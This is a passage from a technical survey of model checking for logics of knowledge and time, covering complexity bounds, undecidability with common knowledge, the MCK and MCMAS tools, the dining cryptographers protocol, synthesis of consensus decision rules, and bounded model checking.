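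This second layer can be much larger than the first. If the labelled model has three states, adding a's belief sets gives up to 2³ × 3 = 24 pairs. Adding b's belief sets over those pairs gives up to 2²⁴ × 3 states, or about 50 million. A third layer, for what a knows about b's knowledge of a's knowledge, could have a number of states about 15 million digits long. Few of these states are reachable in this example, where only seven of the 24 pairs occur. But in the worst case, the number of states in each layer is exponential in the number in the layer before.

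Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden state the 1999 bound exactly in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*. For a model of size m and knowledge operators nested to depth d, the algorithm uses memory polynomial in f(d, O(m)), where f(0, m) = m and f(k + 1, m) = 2 to the power f(k, m). The function f is a tower of exponentials whose height is the nesting depth.

Van der Meyden and Shilov proved a similar lower bound for any algorithm that checks systems with more than one agent. This makes the problem non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas.

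### Counting switches between agents

Nesting alone does not cause this complexity. If agent a cannot distinguish two histories, it has the same belief set after both, so it knows the same things. A formula such as K_a ¬K_a p therefore needs only one layer of belief sets. Engelhardt and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that model checking with a single agent is in PSPACE, however deeply the formula nests. The 1999 algorithm gave a tower of exponentials even for that case.

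The complexity of model checking depends on how often a formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's. A formula's alternation depth is the largest number of knowledge operators in any nested chain, counting neighbouring operators for the same agent as one. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2019) proves that model checking at alternation depth k is (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete. Here 0-EXPSPACE means PSPACE, 1-EXPSPACE means exponential memory, and each further step adds one exponential. The paper's logic has future operators but no past ones.

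| Formula | Alternation depth | Memory for the hardest formulas of that depth |
|---|---|---|
| K_R(bit = 0) | 1 | polynomial |
| K_a ¬K_a p | 1 | polynomial |
| K_1 p ∨ K_2 p | 1 | polynomial |
| K_S K_R(bit = 0) | 2 | exponential |
| K_R K_S K_R(bit = 0) | 3 | doubly exponential |

The exact complexity had been an open question for twenty years. For linear time, the best earlier upper bound at depth k was k-EXPSPACE, one exponential too high. Bozzelli and colleagues remove the inner layers one at a time. In each round, they build the model of belief sets, evaluate the innermost knowledge formulas there, and replace each with a new basic fact. Each round lowers the alternation depth by one and makes the model exponentially larger.

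The algorithm does not need to hold the whole last layer in memory at once. A model with 1,000 states may have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ belief sets, but storing one of them takes only 1,000 bits. The algorithm follows a single path and stores only each agent's current belief set. It also counts its steps so that it can stop when a longer path could not reveal anything new. The count may become exponentially large, but storing it takes only polynomially many digits.

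Bozzelli and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better, using a puzzle about covering a grid with coloured tiles so that neighbouring edges match. For alternation depth k + 1, the length of each row is a tower of k exponentials over a number n. With n = 4, a row has 16 cells at depth 2 and 65,536 at depth 3, and at depth 4 the number of cells has almost 20,000 digits.

A small model cannot count up to such numbers, so it numbers every cell, and knowledge formulas check the numbering. Comparing two long numbers requires matching their digits by position, and these positions are numbers too. The model marks the parts to compare, with some marks visible to one agent and some to the other. Each switch between agents lets the formula check one more level of numbering.

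The lower bound holds with two agents and a fixed formula for each depth, so the model alone can make the problem hard. This matters because engineers usually write short specifications for large systems. In ordinary linear-time model checking, the time to check a fixed formula is proportional to the size of the model. Engelhardt and colleagues show that adding knowledge removes this advantage even for one agent with perfect recall, because checking some fixed formulas is then PSPACE-hard in the size of the model.

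The same bounds apply under asynchronous perfect recall, where agents have no clock. Here the algorithm changes the belief set only when the observation changes. It first applies the ordinary update, then adds every state the system could reach without another visible change. In S1, the first p immediately gives the belief set {0, 1, 2}, because this observer cannot tell how many steps have passed.

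These results describe the hardest formulas at each depth, and many useful formulas are easier to check. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio studied a logic of knowledge and past time and proved that checking time is at most polynomial in the size of the system for positive specifications and at most exponential for negative ones, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

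The twin plant from the previous section helps to explain how nested knowledge can be cheap. Take the requirement that whenever an alarm sounds, S knows that R knows that a fault has occurred:

G(alarm → K_S K_R P e).

The system violates it if there is a run where the alarm sounds, a second run that looks the same to S, and a fault-free run that R cannot distinguish from the second. An algorithm can search for these runs by moving three copies of the model together, without computing belief sets. If the model has 1,000 states, there are at most a billion combinations of states to check. This method fails for a formula such as K_b ¬K_a P e, which is violated if a knows of the fault in some run that b considers possible. As with opacity, comparing a few runs cannot establish this.

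### Adding the past and deadlines

The specifications for faults and secrets have alternation depth 1, even with several observers, because none of them nests one agent's knowledge inside another's. But they use the past operator P, which the 2019 theorem does not cover. In July 2026, Bollig and colleagues showed that checking formulas with alternation depth 1 is EXPSPACE-complete when the formulas may also contain past operators and time limits, so the hardest cases need exponential memory.

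Neither past operators nor knowledge operators have this effect alone. Model checking for linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete even with past operators. It is also PSPACE-complete with knowledge at alternation depth 1 if the only temporal operators are future ones. The combination takes more space because the belief set has to record what may have happened, as well as which state the system may be in now. Suppose a formula depends on which of 30 invisible events have occurred. Each system state can then be paired with 2³⁰ combinations of past events, so in a model with 1,000 states, a single belief set could take about a trillion bits, or 134 gigabytes.

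Most practical requirements need far less. The formula K_a P e concerns only one event, so 2,000 bits are enough for a belief set in the same model. The 2026 result therefore does not make diagnosability or opacity harder to check. It matters when a specification requires an agent to know something about a complicated pattern of past events.

The proof of the lower bound also uses a tiling puzzle, this time with only one agent and one knowledge operator. The system lists the tiles of a grid with 2^m columns, row by row. Each cell includes its column number in m binary digits. A short formula can easily check neighbours within a row, but it can't count the 2^m steps between a cell and the one above it.

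Bollig and colleagues let the system place two tags on cells of its choice and hide the tags from the observer. At the end of the grid, the observer considers every placement possible. The formula requires the observer to know that if the tags mark a cell and the one directly above it, their colours match. The observer knows this only if all such pairs match, so one knowledge operator checks the whole grid. Past-time operators identify these pairs by comparing the column number at the first tag with the numbers of later cells.

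The time limits in this logic can be large without making the formula long. Detection within a million steps takes a million copies of X if an engineer writes out every step, but as a number the deadline has only 20 binary digits. Bollig and colleagues write it as

G(e → F_[0, D] K_a P e),

where the interval [0, D] says when the observer must learn of the fault.

Their operators refer to the first time something happens. For example, F_[5, 10] φ means that φ first becomes true between 5 and 10 steps from now. The usual definition would also accept a φ that is true at step 2 and again at step 7. The two definitions agree for deadlines, whose intervals start at 0. For other intervals, the usual definition makes model checking EXPSPACE-complete even without knowledge. Bollig and colleagues conjecture that adding knowledge and past operators would make it 2-EXPSPACE-complete. All these results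 count time in steps, and continuous time brings further difficulties.

### Why common knowledge is undecidable

Common knowledge removes the limit on how many layers the algorithm might need, because the chains of links that define C_G φ can have any finite length. Van der Meyden and Shilov proved that model checking under perfect recall is undecidable for two or more agents if the logic includes common knowledge and "until", which can also express F and G. No program can give a correct answer for every model and formula in this logic.

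We can see why by using the agents' links to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops. Let c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on be the machine's successive configurations, each consisting of the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's internal state. A finite model with two agents can represent the computation as follows.

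1. Each run writes out two successive configurations side by side, one tape cell per step, followed by an end marker that both agents see. A finite model can check that one follows from the other, because each step of the machine changes the tape only near the head.
2. In some runs, a sees the earlier configuration and b sees the later one. In other runs, they see them the other way round.
3. Agent b therefore cannot distinguish a history that contains c₀ and c₁ from one that contains c₁ and c₂, if it sees c₁ in both. Agent a cannot distinguish the history with c₁ and c₂ from one with c₂ and c₃, if it sees c₂ in both. The chain continues in this way for as long as the machine runs within that length of tape.

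Suppose we require that whenever a run starting with c₀ reaches its end marker, the agents have common knowledge that the machine has not stopped. If the machine stops, it uses only a finite length of tape. For that length, the chain reaches a history where the machine has stopped, so the requirement fails. If the machine never stops, no chain reaches such a history, so the requirement holds.

Links can also lead back to a different configuration with the same successor. But each configuration has only one successor, so such a path can reach a stopped machine only if the computation from c₀ also stops. The requirement is therefore true exactly when the machine never stops, so an algorithm that could always check it would solve the halting problem.

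The construction relies on perfect recall, because the agents have to compare entire tapes. An agent that remembers only its current observation, with or without a clock, sees one cell at a time. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that for such agents, linear-time model checking with common knowledge is in PSPACE. They prove the same for agents with perfect recall that communicate only by synchronous broadcast to the whole group.

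The extended version of the 2019 paper, *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024), adds another exception, for systems where agents do not learn, meaning that they never rule out a run they once considered possible. Model checking these systems with synchronous perfect recall is in PSPACE, even with common knowledge. This helps little with diagnosis, which relies on observations to rule out the fault-free runs after a fault.

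If a system fits none of these cases, an engineer can replace common knowledge with a fixed number of levels of "everyone knows". The problem is then decidable, but with two or more agents each level increases the alternation depth by one.

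## Model checkers for knowledge and what they found, from 2003

In 2003, researchers released two model checkers, MCK from the University of New South Wales and MCMAS from London. Both avoid most of the computation that perfect recall requires by letting agents remember less. MCMAS always uses observational semantics, where an agent's knowledge depends only on its current observation. MCK offers a choice of memory assumptions, but it supports fewer kinds of formula as agents remember more.

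Under observational semantics, an agent knows the same things whenever the system is in the same global state, however it got there. The algorithm therefore needs no belief sets and can label each state of the model once. Engineers can give an agent memory by adding variables to its local state, for example to store its last three observations, but each extra variable can multiply the number of states. If the checker then finds that an outsider never learns a secret, the result holds only for outsiders who remember no more than those variables store.

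### Labelling the states

MCMAS checks formulas of CTLK, which adds knowledge operators to the branching-time logic CTL. Because operators such as AG and EF cover all or some continuations, a formula is true or false at a state regardless of which continuation the system actually takes, so the state can carry a label for it. Raimondi and Lomuscio, in *Towards symbolic model checking for multi-agent systems via OBDD'S*, give a labelling algorithm for this logic, which again starts with the smallest parts of the formula:

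1. Find the reachable states. Start with the initial states, add every state that the system can move to in one step, and repeat until no new state appears.
2. For EF φ, start with the states where φ is true and keep adding states that have a transition into the set. AG φ is true wherever EF ¬φ is false. The other temporal operators work in a similar way.
3. For K_a φ, take the reachable states where φ is false and add every reachable state that a cannot distinguish from one of them. K_a φ is true in all the other reachable states.
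4. For C_G φ, let Q₀ be the set of all reachable states. Let Q₁ be the states where everyone in G knows that φ is true and that the state is in Q₀. Compute Q₂ from Q₁ in the same way, and continue until the set stops changing.

The final set in step 4 is a fixed point, meaning another round would leave it unchanged. The sets can only shrink, so the loop always ends.

In the bit protocol, the algorithm labels K_R(bit = 0) by starting with situations 2, 4 and 6, where the bit is 1. It adds situation 1, because R cannot distinguish it from situation 2. The formula is therefore true in the remaining situations, 3 and 5. The algorithm needs three rounds to find where it is common knowledge that the bit is 0.

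| Set | Situations | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Q₀ | 1 to 6 | |
| Q₁ | 3, 5 | the bit is 1 in 2, 4 and 6, and R does not know the bit in 1 |
| Q₂ | 5 | in 3, S considers 1 possible, and 1 is not in Q₁ |
| Q₃ | none | in 5, R considers 3 possible, and 3 is not in Q₂ |

Unreachable states matter more in a knowledge check than in a temporal one. The sender has four local states and the receiver has three, but only six of the twelve combinations can arise. In one of the impossible combinations, the sender's bit is 1 and the receiver holds a 0. A temporal check can leave this state in the model, because no path from an initial state leads there. If a knowledge check left it in, a receiver holding a 0 could never rule it out, and so would never know that the bit is 0. Huang and van der Meyden add that the algorithm must leave out states that occur only in runs excluded by a fairness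 assumption.

Fairness assumptions can also change whether the protocol satisfies a requirement. The formula AF(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1)), which requires the receiver to eventually learn the bit on every path, is false in the model without fairness assumptions but becomes true if the engineer assumes that the channel works in both directions infinitely often.

### Storing sets of states as decision diagrams

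A model with 100 on/off variables has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, far too many to list. MCMAS and MCK instead describe a set of states by a Boolean function that is 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others. They store this function as a binary decision diagram (BDD).

Kacprzak, Lomuscio and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing BDD and SAT based techniques for model checking Chaum's Dining Cryptographers*, illustrate the idea with the function a ∧ (b ∨ c). A full decision tree for it tests a, then b, then c, and contains seven tests and eight outcomes. Many of the tests make no difference. If a is 0, for example, the result is 0 whatever b and c are. Removing such tests and merging identical branches leaves three tests and two outcomes:

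- Test a. If it is 0, the result is 0. If it is 1, test b.
- Test b. If it is 1, the result is 1. If it is 0, test c.
- Test c. The result is the value of c.

For a fixed order of the variables, every function has exactly one reduced diagram, so a program can detect that it has reached a fixed point by comparing two diagrams.

The labelling algorithm can work on the diagrams without listing the states. Intersection of sets becomes "and", and complement becomes "not". To label K_a φ, the program starts with the diagram for the states where φ is false and removes every variable that agent a cannot see. It accepts a state if some values of the removed variables would put it in the set. The result contains every state that agent a cannot distinguish from one where φ is false. This one operation replaces a separate comparison for each pair of states.

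BDDs are not always small. Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, give the standard example:

(p₁ ∧ pₙ₊₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ pₙ₊₂) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ p₂ₙ).

If the diagram tests the variables in numerical order, it has to keep track of the first n values before it reaches any of their partners, and it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes, or about two million for n = 20. If it tests each variable next to its partner, 42 nodes are enough for the same n. Model checkers therefore try to improve the order while they run, but for some functions every order gives a large diagram.

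### The cost in the worst case

The complexity of model checking CTLK depends on how the engineer describes the model. Lomuscio and Raimondi, in *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, show that the problem is P-complete if the input lists every state, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. In practice, the input is usually a program made of several components running in parallel. Twenty components with ten states each take 200 states to describe, but they have 10²⁰ combinations. Measured against this shorter description, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

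Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can examine the states one at a time. To evaluate K_a φ, it searches for a reachable state where agent a has the same local state and φ is false, storing only the state it is currently examining. This can take exponential time. BDD tools are designed to save time but can use exponential memory.

Model checking CTL without knowledge is already PSPACE-complete for such programs. Under observational semantics, it remains PSPACE-complete when knowledge is added, however often a formula switches between agents. Under perfect recall, each further switch can add an exponential to the complexity.

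### What MCMAS accepts

An MCMAS model describes each agent by its variables, its actions, a protocol that lists the actions allowed in each local state, and rules for updating the variables after all the agents have acted. A special agent, the environment, can represent things such as an unreliable channel. Formulas can contain operators for individual, distributed and common knowledge. When a formula is false, MCMAS can often display a counterexample.

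Lomuscio and Raimondi (2006), in *Model Checking Knowledge, Strategies, and Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, added operators for what a group of agents can achieve by choosing its actions. These operators are easy to misread when agents have limited knowledge. In one of their examples, an agent cannot distinguish two states that require different actions to win. Each state has a winning action, so the basic check reports that the agent can win, although it could only do so by guessing. MCMAS therefore has an option that makes an agent act the same way in states it cannot distinguish. With this option, the formula expressing that the agent can win is false.

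The tool's developers used it to check a contract for supplying software and hardware. One specification was that a client who has not broken the contract knows that either the system is correctly installed or someone will pay a penalty. The model had about a million reachable states, and each check took a few seconds. They also checked other business processes with up to 10¹² states without difficulty.

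The number of states doesn't predict the running time well, because the work depends on the size of the diagrams. In a puzzle about a horse race, the developers found that a model with 40 horses took less time to check than one with 35, because the larger model had a more regular structure.

CTLK cannot express some useful requirements, because each temporal operator needs its own "all continuations" or "some continuation". Kong and Lomuscio (2017), in *Symbolic Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems against CTL\*K Specifications*, extended MCMAS to CTL\*K, which can combine several temporal operators along one path. With this logic, however, model checking becomes PSPACE-complete even when the input lists every state.

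### What MCK accepts

Huang and van der Meyden describe a separate set of algorithms in MCK for each memory assumption.

| Memory | Formulas accepted | What MCK computes |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | any combination of time, knowledge and common knowledge | labels for the states |
| Clock | knowledge and common knowledge within a fixed number of steps | mainly the states possible at each time |
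| Perfect recall | knowledge and common knowledge within a fixed number of steps | all beginnings of runs of that length |
| Perfect recall | what one agent always knows or never knows | all belief sets that the agent can reach |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | what one agent knows always, or after a fixed number of changes in its observation | belief sets, or the states possible after each series of observations |

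Clock semantics is relatively simple when the formula concerns knowledge at one fixed time. Agents know the time, so they need to consider only the states the system can be in at that time. To check what they know at time 5, MCK computes the states reachable from the initial states in exactly five steps and treats them as the whole model.

With perfect recall, MCK has to represent the whole history, so it needs a copy of the state variables for each moment. A model with 30 variables needs 330 to cover ten steps, and the result does not apply beyond the tenth. The algorithm for "always" is not limited to a fixed number of steps, but it lists the agent's belief sets one by one, so Huang and van der Meyden expect it to be impractical when there are many.

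### Tools that model announcements

Some other tools use dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which describes how events change what agents know. For example, the formula [!ψ]φ means that if ψ is true, then φ is true after a public announcement of ψ. To evaluate it, a tool removes the situations where ψ is false and recomputes what everyone knows. Other DEL events can represent private messages or changes in the facts. DEL suits card games, where players learn from what others reveal, but the number of possible deals soon becomes too large for a tool that lists every situation. The model checker SMCDEL uses BDDs instead of listing them.

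In November 2025, Behnke and colleagues proved that model checking with this BDD representation is PSPACE-complete, even for formulas about knowledge with no events. The proof uses the fact that if an agent sees every variable except p, it knows φ exactly when φ is true for both values of p. Nested knowledge operators can therefore express any series of "for all" and "for some" over Boolean variables, and evaluating formulas with such a series is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. With an explicit list of situations, formulas about knowledge and public announcements can be checked in polynomial time, but the list can be exponentially longer than the BDD description.

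SMCDEL can need more than polynomial memory, because even a short announcement, such as the formula with paired variables, can have an enormous BDD. Behnke and colleagues give another algorithm that saves memory by storing only the list of announcements and going through the situations one at a time, but it takes exponential time to evaluate knowledge. They also study mental programs, which are short instructions for changing one situation into another that the agent considers possible. Translating a mental program into a BDD can make it exponentially longer. They had not yet compared the speed of the two representations.

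### The dining cryptographers

Anonymity is a natural requirement to check with these tools, because it concerns what people do not know. The standard example is the dining cryptographers protocol, which David Chaum published in 1988. A waiter tells three cryptographers at dinner that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has arranged to pay the bill. They want to find out whether the NSA is paying, without exposing a colleague who wants to pay anonymously.

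Each pair of neighbours flips a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who is paying announces the opposite. Going around the table, the coins must change from heads to tails as often as they change back, so the true number of differences is even. One false announcement makes the announced number odd. An odd number therefore means a cryptographer is paying, and an even number means the NSA is.

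Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, write the anonymity requirement as a formula. For cryptographer 1, it is

AG((odd ∧ ¬paid₁) → AX(K₁(paid₂ ∨ paid₃) ∧ ¬K₁ paid₂ ∧ ¬K₁ paid₃)),

where AX means "at the next step on every continuation". If the number of differences is odd and cryptographer 1 did not pay, then after the announcements 1 knows that one of the others paid, but does not know which. The same must be true for cryptographers 2 and 3. A further formula covers the case where the NSA paid:

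AG(even → AX C(¬paid₁ ∧ ¬paid₂ ∧ ¬paid₃)).

Here the three cryptographers must gain common knowledge that none of them paid. Both formulas are true of the protocol.

We can check the anonymity formula by hand. Suppose cryptographer 2 paid. Cryptographer 1 cannot see the coin shared by 2 and 3. If that coin had landed on its other side and 3 had paid instead, 2 and 3 would have made the same announcements. Cryptographer 1 therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even with perfect recall and unlimited computing power.

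van der Meyden and Su (2004), in *Symbolic Model Checking the Knowledge of the Dining Cryptographers*, verified the protocol automatically with BDDs. They assumed perfect recall, which is manageable here because each formula they checked concerns one cryptographer's knowledge. MCK now includes their algorithm. They argued that earlier model checkers for security could not verify this protocol. Such tools typically searched for a reachable state where something had gone wrong, but a breach of anonymity is not visible in a single run.

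The protocol works for any number of cryptographers, which makes it a useful benchmark. With n cryptographers, there are n + 1 possible payers and 2ⁿ ways for the coins to land, which gives 32 starting situations for three cryptographers and about 22 million for 20. Kacprzak and colleagues used several versions of the protocol, including some where participants may cheat, to compare the BDDs in MCMAS with depth-limited search in another tool, VerICS. Neither method was better in every case. The developers of MCMAS later found their tool more efficient than MCK on this protocol when both used observational semantics.

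The anonymity formula covers only what each cryptographer knows alone. If cryptographer 2 paid, cryptographers 1 and 3 can identify the payer by telling each other that they did not pay. The formula also does not account for probability. If the coins landed heads 99 times out of 100, and cryptographers 2 and 3 were equally likely to pay, the formula would still be true because the hidden coin could have landed either way. But cryptographer 1 could guess who paid and be right 99% of the time.

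### Programs that act on knowledge

In the studies so far, engineers wrote a protocol and then checked what its agents knew. They can also start from the knowledge that an agent needs before it acts, and write a knowledge-based program with instructions such as "keep sending the bit until you know that the receiver has it". A computer cannot run this instruction directly, because it does not specify how the sender can tell. An implementation replaces each knowledge condition with a test on the agent's local state that gives the same answer. In the bit protocol, the test is whether the sender has received an acknowledgement.

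In *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation*, Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden used a model checker to help find such tests for extensions of the dining cryptographers protocol. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, Huang and van der Meyden then extended MCK to find the tests automatically, a process called synthesis.

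In synthesis, agents' actions depend on what they know, and their knowledge depends on how everyone acts. Under clock semantics, this dependence is not circular when the conditions concern only the present. The possible states at time 0 determine what each agent knows, and therefore what it does. These actions determine the possible states at time 1, and so on. There is therefore exactly one implementation, and MCK can work it out step by step.

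### Deciding as early as possible

Alpturer and colleagues used checking and synthesis to find out whether consensus protocols make agents wait longer than necessary. Each of n agents starts with a preferred value, and up to t agents may be faulty. In the simultaneous version, all nonfaulty agents must decide on the same value in the same round, and at least one agent must have started with that value.

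The study covers two kinds of failure. An agent that crashes sends only some of its messages in the round when it crashes and none afterwards. An agent with sending omissions may fail to send one or more of its messages at any time, but it still receives everything others send it.

A faulty agent may not know that it is faulty, so the decision rule uses a form of belief. Let N be the set of nonfaulty agents. Agent a believes φ if

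K_a(a ∈ N → φ),

which means that a knows φ is true provided that a itself is nonfaulty. Common belief among the agents in N has the same definition as common knowledge, with this belief in place of knowledge. The knowledge-based program is then:

1. Wait until, for some value v, you believe that the nonfaulty agents have common belief that some agent preferred v.
2. Decide on the smallest such v.

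No correct protocol that sends the same messages can decide earlier than this under the same preferences and failures. MCK can therefore test a published protocol by checking whether the condition in step 1 ever becomes true before the protocol decides.

Earlier research had mostly applied such rules to agents that send their entire local state in every round. This gives them as much information as possible, but the states can grow exponentially. Alpturer and colleagues instead studied protocols with short messages, beginning with FloodSet, from Nancy Lynch's textbook *Distributed Algorithms*. In every round of FloodSet, each agent sends the set of values it has seen. After t + 1 rounds, it decides on the smallest value in its set. At most t agents can crash, so at least one of these rounds has no crash, and after that round all the remaining agents have the same set.

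MCK showed that FloodSet sometimes waits too long. With three agents and up to two crashes, the agents can decide after two rounds instead of three. With n agents and up to t crashes, they can decide after n − 1 rounds whenever t is at least n − 1. By then, either a round has passed without a crash, or an agent has crashed in every round and at most one is left. For smaller t, the textbook rule is already the best possible.

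Alpturer and colleagues next let each agent count the messages it received in the latest round, including one from itself, as Castañeda and colleagues had proposed for a version of consensus where agents may decide at different times. Alpturer's group guessed that the count would not help with simultaneous decisions, but MCK found a counterexample. An agent that hears only from itself knows that all the others have crashed, so it can decide immediately. If four of five agents crash in the first round before sending anything, the fifth can decide after one round instead of four. Hearing from just one other agent is not enough for an early decision. Letting agents remember the previous count as well made no further difference.

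MCK also synthesized decision rules directly. For FloodSet with three agents, one possible crash and two values, the synthesized rule allows no agent to decide at time 1. At time 2, the condition for deciding on a value is true exactly when the agent has seen that value, as in the textbook rule. When t was at least n − 1, synthesis produced the earlier decision time in every case the researchers could check.

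They used another knowledge-based program, with two values, 0 and 1, for the version where agents may decide at different times. An agent decides 0 if it started with 0 or knows that another agent has just decided 0. It decides 1 if it knows that nobody is deciding 0, and otherwise it waits. MCK synthesized implementations for both kinds of failure. In the simplest implementation, agents announce only their decisions, and an agent that has not decided 0 by time t + 1 decides 1.

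### How far the consensus study could scale

The researchers stopped each computation after ten minutes. These are their times for simultaneous decisions with two values and at most one crash.

| Agents | FloodSet, checking | FloodSet, synthesis | With a message count, checking | With a message count, synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 s | 0.24 s | 0.09 s | 0.34 s |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 0.59 s | 0.29 s | 1.2 s |
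| 4 | 0.67 s | 2.7 s | 5.3 s | 24 s |
| 5 | 6.2 s | 26 s | over 10 min | over 10 min |
| 6 | 73 s | over 10 min | over 10 min | over 10 min |

Each extra agent multiplied the time for checking FloodSet by a larger factor than the one before, rising from about 2 to about 12. Allowing more crashes also slowed synthesis. With four agents, synthesis took 2.7 seconds when one crash was possible and almost six minutes when four were. More time would not have helped much, because in early tests a few of the unfinished cases ended within five hours but many were still running after two days.

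More complicated protocols reached the limit with fewer agents. With both the current and the previous count, checking three agents took four to five minutes, and four agents took too long. MCK could check only two agents for a protocol by Dwork and Moses, in which agents track which others have failed. Synthesis for decisions at different times was also limited to two or three agents, depending on the messages.

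Alpturer and colleagues call this scaling disappointing. It is poor partly because every agent sends a message to every other agent, which makes n(n − 1) messages per round, and partly because the BDD algorithms tend to handle only about 100 to 200 Boolean variables. The knowledge condition is a large part of the difficulty. A depth-limited method took about two minutes to check the Dwork–Moses protocol with five agents against the basic consensus requirements, which do not mention knowledge, but it cannot handle the common-belief condition needed to show that agents decide as early as possible.

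The researchers concede that results for a few agents prove nothing about larger systems. They recommend using synthesis on the smallest cases to suggest a rule, checking the rule on slightly larger ones, and then looking for a general proof. For simultaneous decisions under crashes, they later proved by hand that their results for FloodSet and both counting variants hold for any number of agents.

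## Searching only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 2003

The BDD algorithms in MCMAS and MCK usually compute every reachable state before they evaluate a formula, and they often run out of time or memory at that step. Bounded model checking examines only what can happen within k steps of the start. If it finds no violation, it increases k and searches again. Penczek and Lomuscio extended the method from purely temporal specifications to knowledge in 2003.

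Kacprzak, Lomuscio and Penczek, in *From bounded to unbounded model checking for temporal epistemic logic*, use an example with two trains that share a tunnel with room for one. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and both start away. A train can enter only when the light is green. The light then turns red until the train leaves. At each step, one train approaches, enters or leaves. A train's local state is its own position, without the colour of the light, and the agents have observational semantics.

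The system has eight reachable states.

| Steps needed | New states (train 1, train 2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (away, away) |
| 1 | (waiting, away), (away, waiting) |
| 2 | (waiting, waiting), (tunnel, away), (away, tunnel) |
| 3 | (tunnel, waiting), (waiting, tunnel) |

### Turning the search into a Boolean formula

Suppose an engineer wants train 1 to know that train 2 is not in the tunnel whenever train 1 is waiting and this is true:

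AG((waiting₁ ∧ ¬tunnel₂) → K₁ ¬tunnel₂).

A violation consists of two reachable states that look the same to train 1. In both, train 1 is waiting, but train 2 is in the tunnel in only one of them. The checker looks for two paths that lead to such states. It describes each state with five bits, two for each train and one for the light, and writes a Boolean formula with these conditions:

1. Both paths begin in the initial state.
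2. Each later state on a path follows from the one before it by a permitted transition.
3. At some step of the first path, train 1 is waiting and train 2 is not in the tunnel.
4. At some step of the second path, train 1's two bits have the same values as in that state, and train 2 is in the tunnel.

A satisfiability (SAT) solver then searches for values that make the Boolean formula true. For k = 1, each path has two states, so the formula has 20 variables. It has no solution, and neither does the 30-variable formula for k = 2. For k = 3, the formula has 40 variables and the solver finds a solution. On the first path, train 1 approaches and waits. On the second, both trains approach and train 2 enters the tunnel. Together, the two paths show the engineer why train 1 does not know.

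The number of paths depends on the formula. Each "a does not know" adds a path, because the checker has to show that the alternative is reachable. Denying common knowledge adds k paths, since the encoding allows chains of up to k links between indistinguishable states. The encoding also affects the speed. In *Improved Bounded Model Checking for a Fair Branching-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Huang, Luo and van der Meyden identified several inefficiencies in earlier encodings and developed one that performed better on a range of examples.

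### How a loop stands for an infinite run

Some requirements fail only on an infinite run. For example, AF K₁ ¬tunnel₂, or "train 1 eventually knows that train 2 is not in the tunnel", fails if, on some run, train 1 never knows this. A finite path alone cannot show this failure, because train 1 might learn it at the next step.

The checker therefore looks for a path whose last state has a transition back to an earlier one. In the example, train 2 can approach, enter and leave while train 1 stays away. This path has three states, and the third leads back to the first, so repeating it gives an infinite run. Train 1 is away throughout this run, and train 2 is in the tunnel in one of the reachable states where train 1 is away, so train 1 never knows that the tunnel is free of train 2. The checker can find this counterexample at k = 2 using four paths, one for the loop and one for each of the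 loop's three states to reach the alternative state with train 2 in the tunnel.

If the engineer makes a fairness assumption, such as that train 1 enters the tunnel infinitely often, the loop must satisfy that assumption too. This loop does not, so the checker would reject it.

A loop of states is enough here because train 1's knowledge depends only on the current state. If train 1 had a clock or perfect recall, its local state would differ on every pass through the loop, and it might know something on the second pass that it did not know on the first.

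Loops also work for some requirements with time limits. Woźna-Szcześniak (2014), in *Checking EMTLK Properties of Timed Interpreted Systems via Bounded Model Checking*, adds a whole-number clock to the model for each time interval in the formula. Once a clock passes the largest number relevant to the model or the formula, its exact value makes no difference, so a finite model is enough.

### Why the method can refute knowledge but not establish it

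Bounded model checking works on formulas in the existential fragment, where negation applies only to basic facts and every temporal or knowledge operator requires at least one path or situation. EF φ is in the fragment because one path that reaches φ makes it true. So is "a considers φ possible", which means ¬K_a ¬φ, because it is true if φ holds in one reachable situation that a cannot distinguish from the actual one. K_a φ is not in the fragment, since φ has to hold in every reachable situation that a cannot distinguish from the actual one.

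An engineer usually wants to check a universal requirement, such as AG(p → K_a q). The checker searches for a witness to its negation, EF(p ∧ ¬K_a q), which is existential. Two paths may be enough to show that the requirement is false. If it is true, the search finds no witness at any depth, and the checker has to cover the whole model to prove it.

The method is suited to finding an operator who fails to notice a fault, but not an outsider who learns a secret. Secrecy has the form AG ¬K_a s, so a violation has the form EF K_a s. To confirm a violation, the checker would have to show that s is true in every situation the outsider considers possible. Kacprzak and colleagues exclude such mixed formulas. One of their two train requirements, that a train outside the tunnel never know whether the other train is inside, is also mixed.

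### Knowledge that disappears at depth 3

Suppose a checker ignored this restriction and evaluated K₁ only on the states within two steps of the start. Train 1 is waiting in two of them, (waiting, away) and (waiting, waiting), and train 2 is outside the tunnel in both. The checker would therefore report that whenever train 1 is waiting, it knows that train 2 is outside the tunnel. That report would be wrong, because train 1 is also waiting in (waiting, tunnel), which is reachable in three steps.

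Train 1 never had this knowledge, even when the search stopped at depth 1, because an agent with observational semantics has to consider every reachable state with the same observation, however long the system takes to get there. The checker would have reported a nonexistent violation of the secrecy requirement. A deeper search can overturn a report that an agent knows a fact, but not a report that the agent does not know it, because the indistinguishable state where the fact is false remains reachable.

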